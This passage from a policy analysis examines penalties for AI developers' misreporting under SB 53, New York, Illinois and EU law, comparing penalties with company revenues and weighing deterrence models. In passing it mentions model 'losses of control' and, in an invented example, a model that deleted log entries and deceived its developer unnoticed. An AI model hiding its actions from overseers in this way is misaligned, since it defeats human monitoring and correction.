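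SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly through the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful" business practices. California courts let the state prove an unlawful practice by showing a violation of almost any other law. If Bonta used SB 53 this way, each violation would carry the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of up to $2,500. He would need to claim SB 53's own penalty separately to seek $1 million.

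Pusateri objected that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack, the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

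### Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law

Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, the maximum under section 17206 of the Business and Professions Code. A judge must impose some penalty for each violation found, as the California Attorney General noted in an earlier suit against Hyundai.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum per violation | $1 million | $2,500 |
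| What the state must prove | A missing or noncompliant document, a banned false statement, an unreported critical safety incident or a broken framework | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice |
| Reasonable good-faith belief | Protects the developer from a false-statement claim | Not a general defense, but can reduce the penalty |
| What the judge considers | Severity of the violation | Seriousness, number of violations, duration, willfulness and the defendant's wealth, among other things |
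| Time limit for suing | Probably one year | Four years |
| Other remedies | None in the penalty clause | Court orders and restitution |

At the lower maximum of $2,500 per violation, it would take 400 violations to equal the $1 million maximum for one violation under SB 53. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the penalties could total at most $400,000, which is less than the maximum for one unreported incident under SB 53.

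The total could be much higher if the court counted violations per person instead. In *Jayhill* (1973), a case about encyclopedia salesmen, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each customer who heard a misrepresentation. If OpenAI had made misleading safety claims to 10,000 customers, the maximum for two defendants would be $50 million. A court might well count fewer violations for a statement on a website, because many customers never read it.

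Bonta is also seeking restitution and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. These amounts could exceed the penalties, but he would have to connect specific sums to specific misconduct. It is not obvious how much OpenAI earned from any careless testing of its models, or how many customers would have left if they had known about it.

A court order could affect OpenAI more than a financial penalty. A judge could require the company to change how it tests models. Anyone who intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law faces a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

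Nuisance claims can also be expensive for companies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld much of an order requiring paint companies to fund the removal of lead paint from homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million. The state can't count on a similar result here, because in 2021 a California judge rejected nuisance claims that several local governments had brought against opioid manufacturers.

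A higher penalty cap in SB 53 would not have made the July attack reportable. Even a $100 million penalty for a missing incident report would not apply to a company with no duty to file one. SB 53 also did not require OpenAI to report as incidents the more than 50 losses of control it had not made public, unless they met the law's narrow definition.

The Unfair Competition Law has no list of reportable incidents, so Bonta could sue over conduct that SB 53's reporting rule did not cover. But it is a poor substitute for a duty to report, because a fraud claim requires a misleading statement or omission. A company that had never claimed its test environments were secure would be harder to accuse of deceiving anyone about them.

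### Whether SB 53 was meant to punish

SB 53 arguably worked much as the Legislature intended. In the law's findings, the Legislature wrote of "building a robust and transparent evidence environment" and of helping the government monitor and respond to new risks. It also provided that SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law, so legislators presumably expected prosecutors to keep using consumer law against harmful conduct. On this view, the penalty only has to be large enough to make companies file their documents, and a suit like Bonta's is the normal way to deal with an attack.

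SB 53 did produce some useful evidence. It requires OpenAI to publish a written framework and follow it, so the Midas Project could compare three model releases with that framework.

The July attack is still a problem for this view, because a system meant to gather evidence required none about one of the year's most alarming AI incidents. The public had to rely on OpenAI's own disclosures and on outside investigators. OpenAI limited those investigators to 18 days of activity, according to Mission Local, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from the Attorney General's investigation. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

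The governor's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Legislature would have to revisit the definition of a critical safety incident on its own initiative.

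As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a penalty under SB 53 or of a suit by Attorney General Bonta seeking one. A secret penalty is very unlikely, because the state can recover one only through a civil action. Bonta still has time to sue over the missing risk tiers. If the one-year limit applies, he has until June 2027 to sue over the GPT-5.6 preview. If he treated the same breach as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, he would have until 2030, but the penalty would be at most $2,500 per violation.

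## How large are the penalties next to the firms' revenues?

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to September 30, 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to the stock market filing covered by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. California's $1 million maximum equals about eight minutes of that revenue, and the $3 million maximum for later violations in New York and Illinois equals about 23 minutes. The EU's ceiling is far higher for most large developers, but for Anthropic in 2026 it is still less than a day's revenue.

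### What the firms take in

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The company is not listed and declined to comment. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, reported revenue of $14.6 billion, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in $127.58 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

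Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, and Microsoft about $282 billion for its financial year to June 2025. Both companies' revenues have grown since, so the times for them in the table below are somewhat too long.

The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts cloud companies' sales of its models as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the European Commission accepted each company's own accounts, two developers whose customers spent the same amount could therefore face different maximum fines.

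### The penalties as minutes of revenue

The table divides each maximum penalty by the firm's revenue per minute. The EU column uses 3% of turnover in the preceding financial year, on the assumption that the whole corporate group's turnover counts. For Anthropic that year is 2025, when revenue was nearly $4.6 billion (Almazora 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Alphabet's 2025 revenue was about $403 billion, and OpenAI's was about $13 billion, according to press accounts. SpaceX's maximum penalty is a rough estimate based on four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

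| Firm | Revenue used | Federal fine for lying ($500,000) | California, or first violation in New York or Illinois ($1 million) | Later violation in New York or Illinois ($3 million) | EU ceiling | EU ceiling as time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion, July–September 2026 | 31 seconds | 1 minute | 3 minutes | $12.1 billion | 8.7 days |
| Microsoft | $282 billion, year to June 2025 | 56 seconds | 1.9 minutes | 5.6 minutes | $8.5 billion | 11 days |
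| Meta | $201 billion, 2025 | 1.3 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 7.8 minutes | $6.0 billion | 11 days |
| Anthropic | $17 billion, July–September 2026 | 3.9 minutes | 7.8 minutes | 23 minutes | $138 million | 18 hours |
| SpaceX (xAI) | $14.6 billion, July–September 2026 | 4.5 minutes | 9 minutes | 27 minutes | About $0.7 billion | About 4 days |
| OpenAI | $10 billion, July–September 2026 | 6.6 minutes | 13 minutes | 40 minutes | About $390 million | 3.6 days |
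| A firm just above the states' revenue threshold | $500 million a year | 8.8 hours | 17.5 hours | 2.2 days | $17 million | 12 days |

Microsoft's and Meta's EU ceilings are exactly 3% of a year's revenue, or 11 days of revenue, because the table uses the same year for the ceiling and for current revenue. A decision against Microsoft today would use its revenue for the year to June 2026, so its actual ceiling is higher than the table shows.

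The last row shows a hypothetical company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer. A $1 million penalty would equal 17.5 hours of its revenue, about a thousand times as long as Alphabet takes to bring in the same amount. So the state caps are highest relative to revenue for the smallest companies they cover.

The federal fine in the table applied under the 2023 order, which has since been revoked, but it still applies to lies told under voluntary programs. The Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine for refusing to answer a survey equals less than five seconds of Anthropic's revenue.

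Fixed caps also shrink relative to a firm's revenue as the firm grows. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so when California's governor signed SB 53 that September, a $1 million penalty equaled about 95 minutes of revenue. A year later, it equaled less than eight minutes. The federal fine has shrunk even further. Almazora's figures imply that Anthropic's revenue was only about $380 million in 2024, the year of the Commerce Department's survey, so $500,000 equaled nearly half a day's revenue then.

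The penalties remain small next to revenue even when violations are counted generously. In the earlier example of Tarn's late report and misleading documents, the highest total was $94 million, under New York's caps and with each day of delay counted as a separate violation. A company of Anthropic's size takes in that much revenue in about 12 hours.

### How last year's turnover lowers the EU ceiling

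The EU's percentage ceiling is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags a growing company's revenue by a year. If turnover grows by a factor of *g* in a year, 3% of last year's turnover equals 3%/*g* of this year's. The ceiling is therefore the full 3% for a company with flat turnover and 2.4% for Alphabet, which is growing at 25% a year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, and at that pace the ceiling falls to 0.25%.

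The result is nearly the same for Anthropic's annual revenue. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If fourth-quarter revenue merely matches the third quarter's, the annual total will be about $50 billion, and the $138 million ceiling will be 0.27% of that.

If the ceiling depends on revenue in the year before the decision, it would jump on January 1, 2027, when 2026 becomes the preceding year. Three percent of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, about eleven times the December figure. If the Commission had a case against Anthropic ready in December, it could then raise the maximum by more than a billion dollars by waiting a few weeks.

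If the courts instead used the year before the breach, the delay would help the developer permanently. The maximum fine for a misleading reply from Anthropic to an information request in autumn 2026 would be $138 million even if the Commission discovered it in 2029, when the company might be many times larger.

The ceiling is a larger share of current revenue when a company is in decline. If a developer's turnover halved, the ceiling would be 6% of current revenue, or about 22 days' worth.

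The states' $500 million threshold is also based on the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's own revenue was about $380 million in 2024, which would have put it below the threshold for all of 2025. But SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, when the 2025 figure began to count.

### A small AI unit in a large group

For an independent AI laboratory with revenue of $100 million a year, the maximum EU fine is the fixed €15 million, or about $17 million at the exchange rate implied by *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026). If Alphabet owned the laboratory and the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum would be $12.1 billion, which is about 700 times as high and 121 times the laboratory's annual revenue.

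In the three states, joining a large group has a much smaller effect. The group's revenue would bring the laboratory over the $500 million threshold and expose it to the penalty clauses, but the maximum penalty for a first violation would stay at $1 million.

SpaceX is an example of a mixed group. Its AI segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, just over half of the group's revenue, and most of the rest came from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The AI segment's revenue comes not only from xAI's models but also from the social network X and from computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google. The maximum fine for a false report about Grok, xAI's model, could therefore depend largely on satellite internet sales and on how much computing capacity xAI's competitors rent.

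A firm's ownership can affect its maximum penalty more than the size of its AI business does. Google and Amazon are investors in Anthropic, but EU competition law normally adds a parent company's turnover only if the parent has decisive influence over the subsidiary, and a minority stake is not usually enough. If the Commission follows that practice, Anthropic's maximum penalty in 2026 is $138 million, and Google's for the same late notice about the same model would be nearly 90 times as high.

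### How many California violations equal the EU ceiling

Anthropic would have to commit 138 violations in California, and a judge would have to impose the $1 million maximum for each, for its penalties to reach its EU ceiling for 2026. That is one violation every two or three days for a year. Reaching its 2027 ceiling would take about 1,500 violations, and for Alphabet the number is already about 12,000.

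Penalties in New York and Illinois could reach Anthropic's 2026 ceiling after fewer violations than in California, because both states set a higher cap for later violations. If that cap applies from the second violation in the same case, 47 violations would be enough. If it applies only after an earlier judgment, a first case would need 138, as in California.

### Ceilings are not fines, and revenue is not profit

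All of these figures are maximums, and the Commission usually stays far below its maximum. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Meta's revenue the year before was about $165 billion, so the fine was roughly 1.4% of the maximum. The same fraction of Anthropic's 2026 maximum would be about $2 million, or 15 minutes of revenue. One case under a different law is weak evidence of what the Commission will do under the AI Act, but it shows that the gap between actual EU and state penalties could be much smaller than the gap between their maximums.

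Comparing a penalty with revenue also makes it look easier to pay than it is, because a company spends most of its revenue on running the business. Alphabet's operating income was $40.58 billion in the third quarter, so $1 million equals about three minutes of operating income, compared with one minute of revenue. SpaceX's operating income was $2.79 billion, so $1 million equals 47 minutes of it, compared with nine minutes of revenue.

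The calculation doesn't work for companies that make losses. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, so $1 million equaled about two and a quarter hours of profit. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to 凤凰网. At the third-quarter rate, it loses $1 million about every 12 minutes.

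A firm's net loss can be a misleading guide to whether it can pay a fine. Anthropic's net loss was $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but ABC News reports that $94 billion of it was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements. Such an adjustment doesn't reduce the money the firm has available to pay.

Cash is probably a better comparison than revenue for these companies, since investors are paying for much of their growth. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The largest fine the European Commission could have imposed on it in 2026 was less than 0.1% of that. The company reported that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, more than four times that maximum fine.

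A very profitable company can still be short of cash. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). It had spent $51.4 billion on capital projects that quarter. A fine at the EU ceiling would have more than doubled the shortfall, while a $1 million penalty would have increased it by about 0.01%.

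## When does a penalty make honest reporting the cheaper choice?

A penalty deters a profit-seeking firm only if misreporting costs the firm more, on average, than the firm gains from it. Revenue matters mainly because it helps determine the gain. Becker (1974; first published 1968) argues more generally in *Crime and Punishment* that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money elsewhere. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as murder and burglary.

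### The basic condition

For a firm that cares only about its average profit, the idea reduces to one line. The firm reports honestly when

*G* < *p* × *F*

- *G* is what the firm gains by misreporting, compared with sending an honest report on time.
- *p* is the probability that it ends up paying a penalty. Somebody has to discover the misreporting, an authority has to pursue it, and the authority has to win. If each step has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, *p* is only 12.5%.
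- *F* is the size of the penalty.

The right-hand side, *p* × *F*, is the expected penalty. For it to exceed the gain *G*, the probability *p* must exceed *G*/*F*. No probability exceeds 100%, so a penalty smaller than the gain can't deter a firm of this kind, however good the investigators are.

What a developer gains by breaking the rules depends on whether its notification is false, late or missing. A developer that files a false report avoids the consequences of an honest one. None of the current laws makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model, so the main consequence of a bad test result often comes from the developer's own framework, which may promise extra safeguards or a pause. Bad results can also put off customers and prompt questions from officials.

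A firm that reports late gains time. The bad news still comes out, but by then the firm may have launched its product, closed a funding round or signed a large contract. If nothing like that happens before the report, the firm gains almost nothing and the delay is probably carelessness, which the formula doesn't describe well.

A firm that doesn't file a report saves the cost of writing it, which is usually small. If the report would have disclosed something damaging, the firm also avoids the same consequences it would avoid by filing a false one, without creating a document that could later be used to prove it lied.

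### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, has grown to take in $185 million a day, about as much as Anthropic. A test shows that its next model can find and exploit serious software flaws. Tarn's framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model, and adding them would delay the release by a week. Tarn expects the model to add 5% to its revenue, so the delay would cost 0.05 × 7 × $185 million, or about $65 million. It could avoid the delay by writing in its transparency report that the test found nothing.

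| Penalty that Tarn risks | Amount | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| One violation in California, at the maximum | $1 million | No probability is high enough |
| Ten violations in California, at the maximum | $10 million | No probability is high enough |
| EU fine at the 3% ceiling, on turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | 11% |
| EU fine at 1.4% of that ceiling | $8.4 million | No probability is high enough |

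If Tarn has a 20% chance of paying, each California violation penalized at the maximum has an expected cost of $200,000. Honest reporting is then cheaper only if Tarn would otherwise risk about 324 such violations. New York's higher cap for later violations reduces this to 109, if it applies from the second violation in the same case. One false claim in one report would lead to far fewer violations than either number.

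The EU row uses turnover of $20 billion because the ceiling is based on the preceding year's turnover, when Tarn was less than a third of its present size. The last row assumes the Commission would fine Tarn the same fraction of the ceiling that it fined Meta under the Digital Markets Act in 2025. If the Commission were that lenient, the EU fine would deter this lie no better than California's.

The 5% figure is a guess, and $65 million probably overstates the loss, because some customers would buy a week later and Tarn would save some computing costs in the meantime. But even a gain one-tenth as large, $6.5 million, would be more than six times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

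California's penalty is more effective for routine paperwork. The Commerce Department estimated that its own reporting rule would take 330 hours a year. If California's paperwork takes as long, it costs about $100,000 a year at an assumed $300 an hour, so a $1 million penalty for skipping it deters a developer when the chance of being penalized is above about 10%. SB 53 therefore gives a large developer a decent financial reason to file its documents, but very little financial reason to include bad news in them.

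*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses almost the same formula for companies that handle personal data in India, but adds a loss of reputation, *L*, to the fine. In its example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, and the damage to reputation is 1 billion. If the chance of a breach and a sanction is 15%, breaking the rules has an expected cost of 525 million rupees. Compliance becomes cheaper once that chance reaches 2.9%, so the book concludes that detection matters more than the size of the fine. That conclusion depends on a maximum fine 25 times the cost of complying. Tarn's gain is 65 times California's maximum fine, so better detection alone would not help.

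Being caught may also cost more than the fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an operator that must remove people's data from its AI models, and adds the cost of a forced correction to the fine. A suspension of sales in the EU would also add to the cost. The paper assumes that the auditor already knows basic facts about the AI model, for example from official registries, and false notifications would undermine that assumption.

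### Whether a higher fine can replace detection

For a firm that cares only about its average loss, a 20% chance of paying $10 million is the same as a 2% chance of paying $100 million. Becker showed that the cheapest way to deter such offenders is a tiny chance of a huge penalty, because investigators are expensive and a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. He also suggested that judges and juries might refuse to convict if punishments became too harsh. The three states' fixed caps rule out this strategy, because officials can't make up for rare detection by seeking penalties above the cap.

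Raising the fine can also lead officials to audit less often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties" in models where an inspector chooses each time whether to carry out a costly audit. If an audit costs the agency *c* and catching a violation is worth *B* to it, the agency audits only when it thinks the chance of a violation is at least *c*/*B*. In equilibrium, firms violate at exactly that rate. The agency audits at rate *G*/*F*, where *G* is a firm's gain from lying and *F* is the fine, which makes firms indifferent between lying and honesty.

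The fine does not appear in *c*/*B*, so in this model raising it does not change the number of false reports. If the EU doubled Tarn's maximum fine from $600 million to $1.2 billion, only the audit rate would change, falling from 11% to about 5%. Researchers still debate how well this result holds when there are many players or they meet repeatedly. An agency can avoid this result by committing to a schedule of audits in advance, as Illinois will do by requiring one every year.

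### Asking a firm to report on itself

Most AI notifications ask a developer to reveal its own problems, so the choice is between disclosing and hoping that nobody finds out. Let *D* be what an honest report costs the firm, including any delay, lost customers and penalties for conduct that the report reveals. A firm that hides the problem pays nothing if it succeeds. If officials catch it, it suffers *D* anyway, plus an extra penalty for concealment, *S*. It reports honestly when

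*D* < *p* × (*D* + *S*)

which rearranges to

*S* > *D* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

For Tarn, *D* is $65 million. The extra penalty must exceed about $259 million if the chance of getting caught is 20%, $65 million if it is 50%, and $7 million if it is 90%. An extra penalty would be unnecessary only if detection were certain.

This version may understate the penalty needed, because it assumes that getting caught brings back the cost Tarn had avoided. A regulator can't delay a release that has already happened. If Tarn keeps the benefit of the early release, the penalty for concealment alone must exceed *D*/*p*, or about $324 million. A caught firm's total loss must always exceed the cost of an honest report, because firms that hide sometimes aren't caught.

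Polinsky, in *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe*, found the same structure for offenders who can lie about how much they can afford to pay. The best fine for the lie equals the fine for the original offense divided by the chance of an audit. If that chance is one in five, the fine for lying should be five times the fine for the offense.

SB 53 sets the two penalties equal. Suppose an honest incident report would also show that Tarn had broken its framework. Tarn could be fined $1 million for the broken framework if it reports, or $2 million if it hides the incident and the state finds out. On those figures alone, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of getting caught is above 50%. In New York the same choice could cost $1 million or $4 million, so the threshold would fall to 25%, again assuming that the higher cap applies within a single case.

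A state can also make honesty cheaper by charging less to offenders who report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to the standard model of enforcement. An offender with a one-in-five chance of paying $1 million faces an expected penalty of $200,000. If the state charges $199,000 to anyone who confesses, confessing is slightly cheaper on average than hiding. The penalty deters the original offense almost as well as before, and the state no longer has to find the people who confess. Offenders who dislike risk also prefer the certainty of a fixed payment. Arun Malik had studied self-reporting under pollution rules a year earlier.

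In a model in *Truth or Consequences?*, Livernois and McKenna (1996) found that, under plausible conditions, lower fines for breaking a pollution standard lead to more compliance when firms must report on themselves. A firm with less to fear from admitting a violation has less reason to hide it, and officials who know about the violation can make the firm fix it. Penalties should therefore be heavy for lying and light for what an honest report reveals. Before SB 53 passed, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggested that reporting systems may work better with safe harbors, which protect those who report. The usual precedent is aviation, where EU rules require reports of safety incidents but limit punishment for the people who make them (*Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026).

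### Rivals and the cost of disclosure

Part of *D* comes from competitors, which is less common in pollution or aviation reporting. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modeled a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a hazard and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning lets defenders patch software or tighten access, but a rival may take it as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more when a rival speeds up, so it stays silent more often.

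In the model, a laboratory's chance of publishing is (*b* − *Kx*)/*C*. Its private benefit from reporting is *b*, its loss if the rival accelerates is *K*, the chance that the rival does so is *x*, and the highest possible cost of preparing the report is *C*. This example uses invented values of $46 million for *b*, 50% for *x* and $200 million for *C*. A laboratory that would lose $20 million if the rival accelerated publishes 18% of the time, and one that would lose $60 million publishes 8% of the time.

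Doubling the benefit to $92 million doubles both rates, to 36% and 16%, but in this example it also makes the rival accelerate after every warning instead of half of them. Ding considers rewards for voluntary reports, not fines, but a fine for silence would affect the laboratory's choice in the same way as a larger reward. A penalty could therefore both lead to more public warnings and speed up the race.

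Confidential reporting helps with this. When Ding adds a narrower confidential channel alongside public warnings, the rival accelerates after far fewer of the public warnings. California's exemption of incident reports from its public records law should also help, since competitors can't normally read them. The exemption doesn't help with the transparency reports, which are public by design.

### Why heavier liability can make a firm look less hard

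So far we have assumed that Tarn already knows about its problem. Often a firm has to look for a problem first, and liability can discourage it from looking. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) developed this argument, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) illustrated it with a simple example.

If a firm doesn't monitor its employees, five of them commit a wrong, and the government detects each wrong with a probability of one in five. The firm pays a penalty *F* for each detected wrong, so it expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F*. If it monitors them, only three commit a wrong, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, partly because the firm's own records now contain the evidence. It then expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × *F* = 1.5*F*, plus the cost of monitoring.

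Monitoring prevented two wrongs but increased the firm's expected penalties by half. A higher penalty makes this worse, because monitoring adds $500,000 in expected penalties at $1 million per wrong and $50 million at $100 million per wrong.

Liability discourages monitoring only when monitoring raises the firm's expected penalties, because the increase in detection outweighs the reduction in wrongs. If monitoring had reduced the wrongs to two and raised detection only to one in three, the firm would have expected to pay two-thirds of *F*, and a high enough penalty would have persuaded it to monitor.

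An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides how closely to watch its own models. Tarn could record everything its models do inside the company and pay engineers to read the logs. Under SB 53, the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so Tarn doesn't have to report a deception that nobody noticed. With better logs, Tarn would find more incidents, and the Attorney General could subpoena the logs.

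The effect should be weaker under SB 53 than in Arlen and Kraakman's example, because a firm that reports an incident on time owes nothing for the incident itself. But the discovery may also expose other breaches or help a plaintiff. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on AI insurance, describes this problem in cybersecurity, where companies suppress investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It suggests making reporting "the path of least resistance".

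Arlen and Kraakman would make the penalty depend on whether the firm monitored itself. Suppose monitoring costs $10 million, and a firm that doesn't monitor expects to pay $20 million in penalties. If proper monitoring frees the firm from liability, it will monitor. Arlen and Kraakman, however, preferred high penalties that fall substantially, but not to zero, for firms that monitor, investigate and report, so that those firms still bear the cost of the harm their business does.

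This works only if a court can tell good monitoring from bad, which is hard when the technology changes every few months. SB 53 partly avoids the problem by holding Tarn to whatever monitoring it promises in its own framework, but Tarn could promise less monitoring.

### Should the penalty grow with the firm?

Many economists and lawyers would object to the EU's turnover-based ceiling. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued that, to deter wrongdoing, courts should ordinarily award more than the harm only when the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If an act does $10 million of harm and wrongdoers pay one time in four, the right amount is $40 million, whoever did it. In *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law*, Abraham and Jeffries (1989) went further, arguing that courts should exclude evidence of a defendant's wealth. A company that pays a dollar loses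 a dollar whether it is rich or poor, so a rational rich company doesn't need a bigger threat to avoid the same act.

That argument is right about wealth, but the gain from hiding a test result grows with revenue. A week's delay to a model worth 5% of revenue costs Tarn $65 million, and it costs a developer with revenue of $500 million a year about $480,000. A $1 million penalty deters the smaller firm if its chance of having to pay exceeds 48%. Once annual revenue passes about $1 billion, the same penalty can't deter this lie even if the firm is certain to pay it.

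A turnover-based fine avoids this. The week's delay costs a firm of any size about 0.096% of its annual revenue, so a fine of 3% of the same revenue deters whenever the probability of being fined exceeds 3.2%. Tarn's threshold in the worked example was higher, at 11%, only because the fine's ceiling was based on the previous year's smaller turnover.

Under Polinsky and Shavell's approach, a firm can also profit from lying when its gain exceeds the expected harm, which suits reporting duties badly. Suppose hiding the test result creates a one-in-10,000 chance of $100 billion in damage, or $10 million in expected harm. With a 20% chance of getting caught, the penalty should be $50 million. Tarn would pay $10 million on average, gain $65 million and keep lying. That is acceptable if the aim is only to make firms bear the harm they cause. But the states banned materially false statements outright,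 and officials can't estimate the harm from a hidden result they have never seen. A better test for a ban is whether the firm profits from breaking it, which depends on the firm's gain.

Turnover is only a rough measure of the gain from misreporting, especially when a small AI unit belongs to a large group. A fine based on the gain itself would be more accurate, but someone would have to prove the amount. The US federal alternative fine, which can apply to lies told to the US government, is twice the gain, so it deters only if the probability of having to pay it is above 50%.

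A maximum fine based on turnover is better than a single fixed cap for an industry whose firms' annual turnover ranges from $500 million to more than $400 billion. Its main defect is that it can be far too high for a minor lie by a company in a large group, but the Commission can correct that by imposing a fine below the maximum.

### Managers, reputation and duty

The formula treats a firm as a single decision-maker, but a particular manager usually decides what goes into a report. That manager may get a bonus for launching on time and leave before officials discover that the report was false, so a $600 million fine might cost the manager nothing. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that managers of publicly traded companies bear much of the burden of monitoring and don't directly pay the company's penalties. But they think their analysis still holds for such companies, because managers care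 a great deal about profits.

The company can fire the manager or withhold a bonus, but it can't recover a $600 million penalty from one person. *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (Shavell 1997) studies how this limit affects the usual rule that a company's liability should equal the harm. *Criminally Bad Management* (Buell 2017) notes that civil liability and pay arrangements have limited effects on managers' behavior. If so, raising the penalty on the firm may improve reporting less than the formula predicts, though a compliance officer who expects to be fired over a missed filing may report more than it predicts.

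Concern for reputation encourages honesty, and at these firms it could easily matter more than a state penalty. At a 20% chance of exposure, California's $1 million penalty would deter Tarn if exposure also cost it $323 million in lost business, which is less than two days' revenue. Losing a few large customers could cost that much. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a reason customers might care: businesses that build on a model bear some of the costs when it proves unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one.

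An honest report can also damage a developer's reputation, so only the additional damage from lying discourages it. Customers must also learn about the lie. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulated populations of self-interested AI creators and users, with press coverage that could damage a creator's reputation. Coverage sometimes led to safe products, but it failed when the information was unreliable or when safety cost too much. Confidential incident reports make reliable coverage harder because journalists can't see which incidents a developer left out.

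Some people also obey the law because it is the law. Livernois and McKenna tried to explain why a surprisingly large share of firms met pollution standards even though their expected penalties were low. They pointed to self-reporting and officials' power to force compliance, but a sense of duty may also have contributed. Becker allowed for this motive by including a term for a person's willingness to break the law, which education might reduce.

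In *Battle for Our Souls*, Arlen and Kornhauser (2023) use psychology to explain when a sense of duty leads people to obey the law. People want to think of themselves as ethical, but they mostly decide quickly and intuitively, and they readily find innocent descriptions of what benefits them. At an AI developer, an engineer who would never sign a false report might still agree that an alarming log entry was "probably just a bug". People need to have the legal duty in mind when they decide, and the company controls much of that through its deadlines, its bonuses and what its managers talk about. Arlen and Kornhauser therefore want companies to lose any expected profit from misconduct and the individuals responsible to face a substantial chance of punishment.

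On this view even a small penalty has some value, because employees learn from it that a false report is illegal and a compliance officer can cite it in an argument. But it can also have the opposite effect if executives come to see it as a fee. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), which models the drug industry, warns that technology companies may treat fines as overhead if safety testing becomes too burdensome. In that model, once nearly all firms have stopped complying, restoring compliance within a given time takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it would have.

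## How likely is misreporting to be discovered?

A firm pays a penalty only if somebody discovers the misreporting, so discovery limits the probability *p* in the previous section's formula. Nobody can yet estimate *p* for frontier AI, because the laws are new and successfully concealed misreporting doesn't appear in any statistics. It is easier to work out who would notice each kind of failure.

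| Source of information | What it can expose | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' own calendar | Late or missing routine filings | Incident reports that officials don't know are due |
| Employees | All three failures | Events that staff don't notice or are afraid to report |
| Independent auditors | All three failures, often months later | Events the developer never recorded |
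| Outside evaluators | False claims about a model's abilities or risks | Incidents outside the material they receive |
| Victims | Late or missing incident reports | Incidents that harm nobody outside the developer |
| Journalists and watchdog groups | Missing or inconsistent public documents | Errors in confidential filings |
| Cloud providers' records | Missing notice of a large training run | Training in the developer's own data centers |
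| Regulators' requests and tests | False claims, and incidents the developer admits when asked | Records the developer holds back |

### Employees who speak up

Employees are the most promising source of information because they can know about an incident before anyone else. At Tarn, the invented developer, only staff knew that the model had deleted log entries.

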